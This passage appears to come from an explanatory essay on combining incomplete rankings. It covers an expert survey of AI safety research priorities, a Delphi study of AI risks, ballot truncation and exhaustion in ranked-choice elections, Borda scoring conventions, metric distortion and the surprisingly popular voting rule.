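| 3 | Forecasting which abilities emerge | 3 | 1 | 21.25 | 16.6 |
| 4 | Testing for deception and scheming | 4 | 3 | 20.19 | 16.4 |
| 5 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 14 | 17.40 | 16.4 |
| 6 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 7 | 18.35 | 16.3 |
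| 7 | Multi-agent security | 7 | 8 | 18.29 | 16.2 |
| 8 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4 | 5 | 19.13 | 16.0 |
| 9 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 3 | 2 | 20.22 | 16.0 |

The new order isn't reliable in detail either. With one pseudo-rating, forecasting stays first. With two to five, monitoring AI agents leads, and with six, detecting hidden abilities does. The broad result is more stable, since testing and monitoring AI systems does well under either method, which supports O'Brien and colleagues' main conclusion. But a funder can't use the survey to determine which of these areas is best.

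Using a single k for every area is also crude, because respondents disagreed much more about some areas than others. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems whose safety can be verified, and their ratings had a variance of 2.63, compared with 0.38 for detecting hidden abilities. Scattered ratings estimate the average less precisely, so they need more shrinkage. But an area's own variance is a poor basis for k when the area has only three ratings. If all three are 5s, the variance is zero, and the area gets no shrinkage even though it needs it most.

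### Shrinking by the share of the panel

Alexander and Mortveit (2026) propose another kind of shrinkage in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*. Their method uses experts' rankings of variables, along with the data, to help choose which variables belong in a statistical model. If an expert ranks m variables, the top one scores 1, the bottom one scores 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between. If an expert didn't rank a variable, it scores 0.5 for that expert, meaning no view. The variable's final score is the average over all the experts.

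If only one of ten experts ranks a variable, and ranks it first, the variable scores 0.55. If nine of the ten rank it first, it scores 0.95. This stops a single enthusiast from dominating the ranking, as Alexander and Mortveit intended.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the share of the panel that ranked the item, whereas with pseudo-ratings it depends only on the number of raters. Three raters have a weight of 60% in a panel of five but only 6% in a panel of 53, although they supply the same evidence. If the survey's averages were shrunk towards the overall means with these weights, detecting hidden abilities would come first and forecasting would drop out of the top ten. That seems too harsh, because the three existing ratings of forecasting don't become less informative when someone who works on hardware security skips the question.

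The method can also penalize a variable for being ranked when experts choose what to rank. If an expert ranks only the two variables they consider essential, the second scores 0 from that expert, while every variable they left out scores 0.5. The expert's second choice then does worse than variables they may have thought irrelevant. Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published tests of the method, so nobody knows how often this matters in practice.

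### Raters who choose their own field

Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for a bias that all of an item's raters share. People tend to go into a field because they think it matters. In this survey they also had a more direct reason to rate their own field highly, since they were told in the introduction that the results would guide funders. Many of those invited had written the papers that defined the areas being rated.

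Shrinkage can make this bias affect the final order more. Suppose everyone adds half a point to their own area's importance rating. With five pseudo-ratings, an area with 16 raters keeps 0.38 of a point, while an area with three keeps only 0.19. Shrinkage gives the popular area an advantage it didn't have before, because the method treats its 16 raters as independent pieces of evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues limited respondents to fields they knew, partly because the list was so long and partly to make the bias more uniform, with every area judged by its own people. This is sensible, because if everyone overrates their own field by the same amount, the order doesn't change, whereas letting people rate anything might give an advantage to the field with the most members in the sample. But it requires the bias to be about equal everywhere, which can't be checked from the survey. The responses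 were anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether experts favoured their own research.

Specialists don't always rate their own category highly. The four areas of deep learning theory have three ratings each, probably from the same three people, and all four rank in the bottom nine. The scores alone don't show whether these areas would do little to prevent severe harm or the three raters score harshly. O'Brien and colleagues cite three of the four areas as evidence that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. Some better evidence for that conclusion comes from two theoretical areas, on agents' incentives and on control theory, which also scored poorly and have ten or more ratings each.

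As with the generous and harsh grant reviewers, nobody can separate a rater's generosity from an area's merit unless the same people rate areas in different categories. Respondents made about ten assessments each, and the average category has about five areas, so a typical respondent probably covered two categories. If all 53 covered exactly two, they could directly link at most 53 of the 190 pairs of categories. The remaining pairs could be compared only through chains of other categories, and those comparisons are weak when so few people form each link.

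A better design would have every respondent rate a few common areas as well as their own. The organisers could then see which respondents rated generously and whether specialists rated an area higher than outsiders did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking future respondents to report their expertise and using it in the analysis, which would help with that comparison. Even with both changes, the survey would still need more raters.

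The researchers describe their results as directional and ask readers to treat the survey as "one piece of evidence among many, rather than as ground truth". They also warn that machine-learning academics may have skewed the responses towards popular topics, and that defining tractability by a two-year, $10 million limit disadvantages work that takes longer or costs more. But their summary for funders cites "strong expert consensus" for dangerous-capability testing, scalable oversight and multi-agent testbeds, even though only three or four people rated some of the specific tests near the top of the list.

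### A panel fifty times the size of an average area's

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with a similar design. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI and, like the five engineers' panel, used a three-round Delphi process.

The panellists stated which of the 24 risks they had expertise in and assessed the severity of only those. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight, so the average risk had about 96 raters, compared with 5.2 per area in the earlier survey. Coverage was still uneven, ranging from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

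Instead of choosing one number, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Saeri and colleagues averaged these distributions over each risk's raters and took the mean severity. The order of the risks comes from comparing those means, since nobody ranked all 24. These are the top five if governments and companies add no new safeguards:

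| Risk | Experts in this risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

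Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. If the panellists' own mean severities had a standard deviation of 0.7, a modest spread on this scale, the standard error with 80 raters would be about 0.08, and the order within the top five would be mostly noise. The study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the first three as the most severe risks in a heading, although the fourth is 0.02 points behind.

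The chances of catastrophe differ more. All five bootstrap intervals include 17% and 18%, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, roughly two and a half standard errors if their raters were independent. The panel therefore probably considers dangerous capabilities more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. No comparable evidence supports an order among the first four. The intervals also understate the true uncertainty, because panellists had seen each other's answers before the final round.

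The choice of measure also changes the order. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with people's, isn't in the top five, even though panellists gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, more than they gave false information. False information makes the list because panellists put more of their probability on the other harmful levels.

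The headline finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is similarly sensitive. Even false information, one of the top five, has an interval that extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues say that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. Harm could count as "catastrophic" because of deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democratic norms, and they doubt that these thresholds are equivalent. Still, defining catastrophe by concrete amounts of harm makes the ratings easier to compare than "agree" and "strongly agree" would be.

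Adding raters reduces the effect of luck but not of self-selection. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. This might matter for environmental harm, which had the fewest raters, 34, and was one of only five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% in a scenario with practical safeguards.

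In one question, Saeri and colleagues avoided self-chosen coverage by showing everyone all 24 risks and asking for up to three that concerned them most. They didn't ask for a full ranking because it would have been tiring, the lower places would have been noisy, and people in a pilot test found ranking beyond the top few artificial. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of respondents, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality tied for fourth with 21.6%. The percentages fit a total of 213 respondents, close to the 214 who finished all three rounds, rather than the full 272. If that total is right, first and fourth place are 11 people apart.

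Weapons and power centralisation are near the top of both orders, but overreliance on AI is 8th among the concerns and 20th by severity. Specialists may know that overreliance is less dangerous than outsiders think, or the severity scale may not measure what worries people about it. Asking everyone to rate the severity of overreliance and comparing specialists' ratings with the rest would help to separate these explanations.

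## Elections in which voters rank only a few candidates

Elections produce far more short rankings than expert panels do. Scottish voters may rank every candidate for their local council, but McCune and Naber (2026) report in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* that 58% of ballots rank fewer candidates than there are seats. A ballot that stops after the first few names is called truncated. Some voters truncate by choice, while others run out of room, since ballots have space for three names in Minneapolis and five in New York City.

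Because an election has no true order of candidates to recover, researchers evaluate short ballots by asking whether longer ones would have changed the result.

### How a ballot runs out

Most of this research concerns instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked choice voting. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate it ranks. This repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots that still count. A ballot is exhausted, and no longer counts, once every candidate it ranks has been eliminated.

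Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, give an example with 500 voters and four candidates:

| | First choices | After C drops out | After B drops out, full ballots | After B drops out, two names per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 134 | 172 | 309 | 172 |
| B | 139 | 155 | – | – |
| C | 107 | – | – | – |
| D | 120 | 173 | 191 | 173 |
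| Exhausted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 155 |

The result depends on 137 voters who rank B first, C second and A third. On full ballots, their votes pass to A, who wins easily. If officials cut every ballot to two names, none of B's 155 ballots lists a remaining candidate after B is eliminated, and D wins by one vote. With one name per ballot, B wins. On the full ballots, A would beat each of the other three head to head, and so would win under both the Copeland and Kemeny rules.

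Ballots become exhausted because votes are counted in rounds. Borda and Kemeny use every name on every ballot at once, so a short ballot contributes less information but never drops out of the count.

### How many ballots run out

Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, analysed more than 600,000 ballots from four American local elections in which voters could rank three candidates:

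| Election | Candidates | Exhausted ballots | Winner's margin | Winner's share of all valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland, 2010 | 10 | 13,800 (11.6%) | under 2,000 | 45.1% |
| Pierce County, 2008 | 4 | 30,463 (10.2%) | about 4,000 | 45.6% |
| San Francisco, 2011 | 16 | 52,665 (27.1%) | almost 30,000 | 43.4% |
| San Leandro, 2010 | 5 | 2,148 (9.6%) | about 200 | 45.7% |

None of the winners had a majority of all valid votes, although supporters of instant runoff often promise one. In all four elections, the number of exhausted ballots exceeded the winner's margin, so those ballots could have changed the result, but Burnett and Kogan couldn't tell whether they would have. In *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?*, FairVote, which campaigns for ranked choice voting, compares casting a ballot that becomes exhausted to voting for a minor candidate in an ordinary election, or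 to voting in a first round but not in the runoff.

Letting voters rank more candidates would help in some places but not others. In San Francisco, 60% of the exhausted ballots named three different candidates, so those voters had used all their slots. In Pierce County, 80% of the exhausted ballots named only one candidate.

In elections with several seats, the number of exhausted ballots can greatly overstate how much voting weight is lost. Under the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of instant runoff, a candidate who reaches a set quota wins a seat, and only the votes above the quota transfer to other candidates, as fractions. McCune and Naber studied 5.5 million ballots from 1,070 Scottish elections. By the final round, 27.9% of ballots were exhausted, but only 7.1% of the total voting weight was lost, because most of these ballots had already helped to elect someone. In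 477 elections in New South Wales, the figures were 20.9% and 6.6%.

### Cutting real ballots shorter

In 2020, Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley simulated elections with four, five and six candidates. According to Dickerson and colleagues, limiting ballots to two names changed the winner in about 20%, 30% and 40% of these elections, respectively, when voters ranked at random. The results were similar when voters preferred the candidates closest to them in an imaginary political space. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) reports that shorter ballots made instant runoff less likely to elect a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head.

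Dickerson and colleagues then did the same with 1,171 real elections, mostly Scottish, in which nobody had a majority of first choices. Cutting the ballots to one name left the winner unchanged in 76.1% of elections, two names in 89.7%, and three names in 96.8%. These percentages leave out elections with too few candidates for the limit to matter. Most of the elections filled several seats, but Dickerson and colleagues recounted them as if each filled only one. Among the 132 single-seat elections, a limit of two or more names changed the winner in three.

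Real elections are much more stable than the simulations, probably in part because they usually have only a few strong candidates. Another reason is that many real ballots are already short, and a limit of three names doesn't change a ballot that lists only two. The 96.8% is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if voters who stopped early had ranked more candidates.

In *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) found that the winner depended on ballot length in 25% of 168 real elections, close to the 26% in Dickerson and colleagues' larger set. In the larger set, the winner on one-name ballots was often the one that differed from the rest. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that with k candidates, as many as k − 1 can win at different ballot lengths, and that one candidate can win at every odd length and another at every even length.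 With four candidates, 24 voters are enough to produce three different winners. However, only one of the 168 real elections had three different winners, and none had more.

All these experiments assume that voters would list the same names in the same order whatever the limit, which may be wrong. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections* reports a clear kink in how fully New Yorkers complete their ballots at the city's limit of five. A voter with only three slots may also save one for a candidate who has a chance of winning.

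### Filling short ballots in

McCune and Naber instead made the Scottish ballots longer. In one extreme test, they added the strongest losing candidate in the next blank space on every ballot that had left that candidate out and still had room. This changed one seat in 745 of the 1,070 elections, or 20% of all seats. Adding the two strongest losing candidates changed the results of up to 754 elections and 21% of seats.

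McCune and Naber also tried a more realistic way of filling in incomplete ballots. If 55 voters ranked A first and named a second choice, with 10 choosing B, 20 choosing C and 25 choosing D, then the ballots that named only A were given second choices in the same proportions. Third and later places were filled in the same way. Only 3.5% of seats went to a different candidate.

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) covers 110 American elections. For each losing candidate, it compares the number of extra ballots the candidate needed to win with the number of exhausted ballots, which ranked none of the remaining candidates. In one New York council race, the runner-up needed extra ballots equal to 17.1% of the total, and 18.2% were exhausted, so she could have won only if nearly all of those voters preferred her. The study then simulates completing the exhausted ballots based on other voters' preferences.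 A different winner was very unlikely in 107 of the 110 elections.

Both studies assume that voters who stopped ranking early resemble voters who continued. McCune and Naber point out that the ballots don't show why people stop. A voter who is indifferent among the remaining candidates has no hidden preference, so their short ballot is already complete.

### Possible and necessary winners

Another approach makes no assumption about the blanks. A possible winner is a candidate who wins under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a necessary winner is one who wins under all of them. Alaska's special election for the US House in 2022 is small enough to work through by hand, because it had only three candidates:

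| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 | 75,787 |

Under instant runoff, Begich has the fewest first choices and is eliminated however voters would have filled in their blank rankings. Peltola then has 91,265 votes and Palin has 86,044, with 11,262 ballots exhausted. Palin would win if at least 8,242 (73%) of the voters who cast those exhausted ballots preferred her to Peltola. Palin and Peltola are therefore both possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. If fewer than 5,221 of Begich's voters had ranked only him, Peltola would have been a necessary winner.

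Under Borda, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, so each blank affects the totals by a single point:

| | Lowest possible Borda score | Highest possible Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | 189,105 | 234,075 |
| Peltola | 170,711 | 203,210 |
| Palin | 149,665 | 184,660 |

Palin can't win, because her highest possible score is below Begich's lowest. Either Begich or Peltola could win. But even if every other blank were filled in Peltola's favor, she would need about two thirds of the voters who named only Palin to rank her second. Only a tenth of the Palin voters who gave a second choice ranked Peltola second.

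This shows the main weakness of the possible-winner concept, which does not account for how plausible each completion is. Of the Begich voters who gave a second choice, 64% chose Palin. If the Begich voters who gave none had split the same way, Peltola would still have won under instant runoff, by about 2,150 votes.

Working out how the missing rankings could affect the result gets harder as candidates are added. For Borda, it is easy to check whether a candidate is a necessary winner. The candidate is compared with each rival separately, with the blanks filled in as badly as possible for the candidate and as well as possible for that rival. If the candidate always stays ahead, no completion can produce a different winner. Checking for a possible winner is harder because a single completion has to keep all the rivals behind the candidate, and a point denied to one rival goes to another. Lirong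 Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2011 that this problem is NP-hard for Borda when the partial rankings can take any form. *Simpler Than You Think* notes that predicting an instant-runoff result from incomplete ballots is also NP-hard. With only a handful of candidates, a computer can search through the completions.

### Which rules tolerate short ballots

Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, tested how often a voting rule picks the same winner from short ballots as from full ones. They drew full rankings from a Mallows model and kept only the top few names on each. The table covers elections with seven candidates and two names per ballot. "Noisy" means φ = 0.9, which in Condorcet's model corresponds to voters who order about 53% of pairs correctly.

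| Rule | 100 noisy voters | 500 noisy voters | 500 random voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 89.5% | 95.2% | 85.9% |
| Borda | 77.2% | 87.3% | 58.4% |
| Instant runoff | 74.2% | 84.6% | 58.5% |
| Maximin | 73.5% | 86.9% | 52.5% |
| Ranked pairs | 72.5% | 86.2% | 51.9% |
| Copeland | 62.0% | 83.8% | 42.5% |

The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, much like the rule that merged the dermatologists' diagnoses. Maximin chooses the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

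Agreement among voters matters more than the choice of rule. When voters ranked about 59% of candidate pairs correctly, two names per ballot were enough for every rule to pick the same winner it would pick from full ballots at least about 95% of the time, even with 100 voters. With 2,000 noisy voters and 20 candidates, the harmonic rule needed six names per ballot to identify its winner reliably, and the other rules needed eight.

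Ayadi and colleagues use "true winner" to mean the candidate who wins under the same rule when ballots are full, who may not be the best candidate in the order that generated the data. The harmonic rule loses little when ballots are short because it gives little weight to low places. A rule that counts only first choices is unaffected by truncation, yet it ignores almost everything that voters know. For a panel trying to find a true order, a rule's tolerance of short lists is therefore not evidence of its accuracy.

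### Scoring a short ballot with Borda

Borda needs a convention for the candidates a voter leaves out, and the choice can reward or punish short ballots. Suppose a voter's full order of five candidates is A, B, C, D, E, but the voter lists only A:

| Ballot and scoring | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ballot | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A, with zero for the rest | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
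| Only A, with the rest sharing the other points | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only A, with points counted up from the end of the list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full ballot gives A a 1-point lead over B. If the voter lists only A, the lead grows to 4 points under zero scoring and 2.5 under sharing. A voter who mainly wants A to beat B therefore gains by leaving out the rest of the ranking. *Scoring Rules and Scoring Runoff Systems* (2020) calls this weakness susceptibility to sincere truncation.

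The third scoring method removes the reward for listing fewer candidates. The last name on the list gets 1 point, the one above it gets 2, and so on, so a full ballot ranking A to E gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Listing only A gives A the same 1-point lead over B as the full ballot, but cuts A's lead over E from 4 points to 1.

The differences between these scoring methods can decide an election. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and two rank them B, C, D, E, A. If everyone submits a full ballot, B beats A by 17 points to 12. If the first three voters list only A, then A wins by 12 to 8 with zero scoring, while B wins by 12.5 to 12 with shared points. With points counted up from the last listed candidate, B gets 10 and A gets 5, and A also finishes behind C and D.

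On an expert panel, the third scoring would penalise a specialist who ranks only the items they know, and zero scoring would give no credit to the items they left out. Neither is sensible if the specialist never read those items. The problem is much smaller when the organisers ask everyone to rank the same number of items. Ayadi and colleagues did this, and zero scoring and shared points gave very similar results.

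### Distortion: the worst that can happen

Even full rankings don't show how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Distortion measures the most harm this missing information can do. It is the largest possible ratio of voters' total dissatisfaction with the chosen candidate to their total dissatisfaction with the best one, across all preference strengths consistent with the rankings.

This ratio has no limit if costs are arbitrary, so theorists usually assume that voters and candidates are points in a space, that each voter ranks the nearest candidate first, and that a candidate's cost to a voter is the distance between them. Under these assumptions, the ratio is called metric distortion. Suppose half the voters rank A above B, the other half rank B above A, and the rule picks A. A's supporters may all be halfway between the two candidates, at a distance of 1 from each, while B's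 supporters are all at B, at a distance of 2 from A. The average distance is then 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, a ratio of 3. The ratio could also be 3 if the rule picked B, since the positions could be reversed.

Therefore, no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for any number of candidates, provided the rankings are complete.

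Short ballots make the guarantee worse. Suppose there are m candidates, each voter lists k of them, and every candidate appears equally often in every position. Whichever candidate the rule picks, the share of voters who listed that candidate is k/m. Those voters may be halfway between the winner and all the other candidates, who are together at a single point, and everyone else may be at that point. The average distance is then (2m − k)/m to the winner and k/m to any of the others, and the ratio is

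(2m − k) / k

David Kempe proved this lower bound in 2020 and found a rule that comes within a constant factor of it. With ten candidates, it gives:

| Names per ballot | No rule can guarantee a ratio below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 3 |

The last row is the limit that applies even to full rankings. Randomness helps a lot when ballots are very short. In the same example with one name per ballot, choosing a random voter's favourite has an expected ratio of only 2.8, because it rarely picks the one bad candidate. Kempe showed that a random rule using only first choices can guarantee an expected ratio of 3 − 2/m, which is also 2.8 here. However, few panels would accept choosing a winner by lottery.

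Ayadi and colleagues calculated a related worst case, using the Borda scores that candidates would have on full ballots. With seven candidates and two names per ballot, the winner under zero scoring may have little more than a third of the best candidate's score. Under Copeland, the winner on short ballots may lose to every other candidate on full ones. The losses from using short ballots were much smaller in their simulations and in samples from a Dublin election.

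The gap is so large because the worst cases are built to be as misleading as possible. In Ayadi and colleagues' construction, the visible part of the ballots produces an exact tie. The candidate who wins the tie-break is last on every ballot that doesn't list them, while a rival is just below the cut-off on every ballot that omits the rival. In real elections, a candidate whom many voters place near the top is usually acceptable to many others too, so the visible rankings are a good guide to the hidden ones. Worst-case bounds can rule out guarantees, but they are a poor way to predict the error in a particular election.

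### What carries over to expert panels

Truncation works the same way mathematically for experts as for voters, but the high rates of agreement between truncated and full ballots come mostly from elections in which thousands of voters choose one winner. Agreement is lower in small groups. When Ayadi and colleagues drew samples of 50 voters from the Dublin election, which had 12 candidates, ballots with three names produced the same winner as full ballots 92% of the time under the harmonic rule, 82% under instant runoff and about 75% under the other rules. Expert panels often have fewer than 50 members, and many need a whole ranking.

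Distortion is only partly relevant to expert rankings. It measures dissatisfaction, which matters if the consensus ranking is a compromise. If the ranking is an estimate, the strength of an expert's judgement matters only as evidence. One way to collect that evidence is to ask for scores as well as ranks, as the grant panel did.

Short lists can preserve most of the consensus when raters agree, as the example of five engineers ranking eight code snippets shows. Suppose each engineer had named only the three easiest snippets. All five would have listed 1 and 2, two would have added 4, two would have added 5, and expert A would have added 3. If we count unlisted snippets as harder than listed ones but don't compare them with each other, the Kemeny rule puts 1 first, then 2, then 4 and 5 tied, then 3, and leaves the order of 6, 7 and 8 undetermined. The consensus from the full rankings was 1,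 2, {4, 5}, 3, 7, 8, 6, so the short lists lose only the order of the three hardest snippets.

The lists do make the middle of the ranking look more settled than it is. Snippet 3 now comes ahead of 7 because one engineer ranked it higher and no one is recorded as disagreeing, although two of the five actually ranked 7 as easier. The lists would also have been useless for finding the hardest snippet. For that, the organisers should have asked for the three hardest instead.

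## When the experts are a minority: asking raters to predict the other raters

Combining rankings helps when raters make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel. If each rater has a 60% chance of ordering two items correctly, the majority of 11 independent raters is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, these figures fall to 25% and 2%, so adding raters makes the consensus more likely to be wrong.

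A majority can be wrong even when every rater reasons sensibly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, 2017) asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Expensive works are rare, so a low guess is reasonable for an unfamiliar piece. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every rater. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while the majority recognised it only 10% of the time.

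In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts the usual view of errors as random noise with the view that some evidence is widely known and some is known only to small groups. A rule that could identify evidence known only to small groups would let an informed minority overrule the rest.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues ask each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how the other raters will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more raters give than the group predicted on average. It can be applied to a single question, unlike methods that weight raters by past accuracy.

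The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect others to get it wrong, while people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

To show why the rule works, Prelec and colleagues use a model in which 20 out of 21 people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two thirds would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two shares and starts with a 7/12 probability that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, someone whose own evidence points to yes is then 2/3 sure, and predicts that the share of people saying yes will be

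2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%

Someone who says no is 5/6 sure and predicts that 71% of raters will say yes. Since two thirds of the raters say yes, the average prediction is 81%. The actual share who say yes is 67%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues also model the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
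|---|---|---|
| Raters who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no rule that uses only answers and confidence can get both questions right.

Each prediction is a weighted average of the share of people who would say yes if yes were correct and the share who would say yes if no were correct, so it falls between the two. The actual share equals the one for the answer that is in fact correct. The correct answer therefore always gets more support than predicted, provided that people are more likely to give an answer when it is true than when it is false.

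The proof assumes a very large panel of honest raters who reason by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that they share the same background knowledge, know how people would answer in each case, and have private evidence that is independent given the truth. Real raters won't meet these conditions exactly, but the rule still works under some departures, such as when raters ignore the case they consider less likely when predicting others' answers.

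### Tests on single questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The improvement was largest for state capitals, at 48%. These questions made up 150 of the 490 and suit the rule unusually well, because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital. On general knowledge, the rule made 14% fewer errors. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a piece expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias towards low prices.

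A small test can easily miss the rule's advantage. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, which left few errors to correct. With 50 questions and 30 raters, only 40% of simulated studies showed a statistically significant improvement.

### Why rankings need a shortcut

When there are more than two possible answers, the rule gives each one a score. For rankings, the score of a ranking r is

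V(r) = f(r) × the sum, over all rankings s, of g(s | r) / g(r | s)

Here f(r) is the share of raters who answer r, and g(s | r) is the share of raters they predict will answer s. If everyone follows Bayes' rule, each fraction equals the share expected for s, before anyone has private evidence, divided by the share expected for r at that same point. The fractions therefore add up to 1 divided by r's expected share, so V(r) is r's actual share divided by its expected share. In the Philadelphia example, V is 0.8 for yes and 2 for no.

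In a large panel, the true ranking gets the highest score if the raters who give each ranking think it more likely to be true than the other raters do. But each rater would have to predict what share of the panel gives each possible order. Five items have 120 orders, and 36 items have about 4 × 10⁴¹. The panel would also have to be much larger than the number of orders to estimate the shares accurately.

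Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, avoid this by asking each rater to predict only the most common order, then applying the rule to each pair of items separately. They tested the method on 720 online workers, using questions about four items each. The workers' own rankings and their predictions were both about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining them gave significantly better results. With full rankings and predictions from 20 raters per question, the method beat ordinary voting rules that used rankings from 60.

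For a pair of items, the scoring formula reduces to a simple comparison. Item b goes ahead of item a if

(raters who prefer b) / (raters who prefer a) > (share for b predicted by those who prefer a) / (share for a predicted by those who prefer b)

The raters predict only an order, so the method has to convert their predictions into percentages. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) sets a rater's predicted share for the majority they expect at 55% if they agree with that majority and 90% if they disagree.

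Suppose ten raters prefer a, six prefer b, and all sixteen expect most others to prefer a. The left side is 6/10 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so b goes first. With eleven raters against five, a would go first. Hosseini and colleagues chose the two percentages by searching on the experiment's own data. They report that any values above one half can be used, but the choice can change the order of individual pairs. If the 90% were 60%, a would also go first in the ten-to-six case.

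### Partial-SP and Aggregated-SP

Ranking 36 items is too much work for most raters, so Hosseini and colleagues give each rater subsets of k items. For each subset, the rater ranks the items or names the best few, and predicts what the other raters will say about it. The researchers' two methods differ in when they use the predictions.

Partial-SP corrects each subset before merging:

1. For every pair of items in a subset, use the raters' own answers and predictions to decide which item goes first.
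2. Combine these results into a corrected ranking of the subset.
3. Merge the corrected rankings of all the subsets with an ordinary rule, such as Borda or Copeland.

Aggregated-SP merges the raters' own answers first:

1. Apply an ordinary rule to the raters' answers on each subset, which gives every item a score.
2. Keep the predictions separate, so that they remain linked to the answers of the raters who made them.
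3. Decide the order of each pair as before, but with the items' scores in place of the numbers of raters who prefer them. These pairwise results give the final ranking.

### The experiment

Hosseini and colleagues recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each domain had 36 items in 12 overlapping subsets of five. Sixteen people answered each question in each of nine formats, two of which did not ask for a prediction.

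Naming the best two of five items orders 6 of the 10 pairs, since each chosen item ranks above the three others. The table compares the seven formats that included predictions:

| Rater's own answer | Prediction | Pairs ordered by the answer, of 10 | Pairs ordered by the prediction, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Full ranking | 10 | 10 |
| Best three | Full ranking | 6 | 10 |
| Best two | Best two | 6 | 6 |
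| Full ranking | Best one | 10 | 4 |
| Best one | Full ranking | 4 | 10 |
| Best one | Best three | 4 | 6 |
| Best one | Best one | 4 | 4 |

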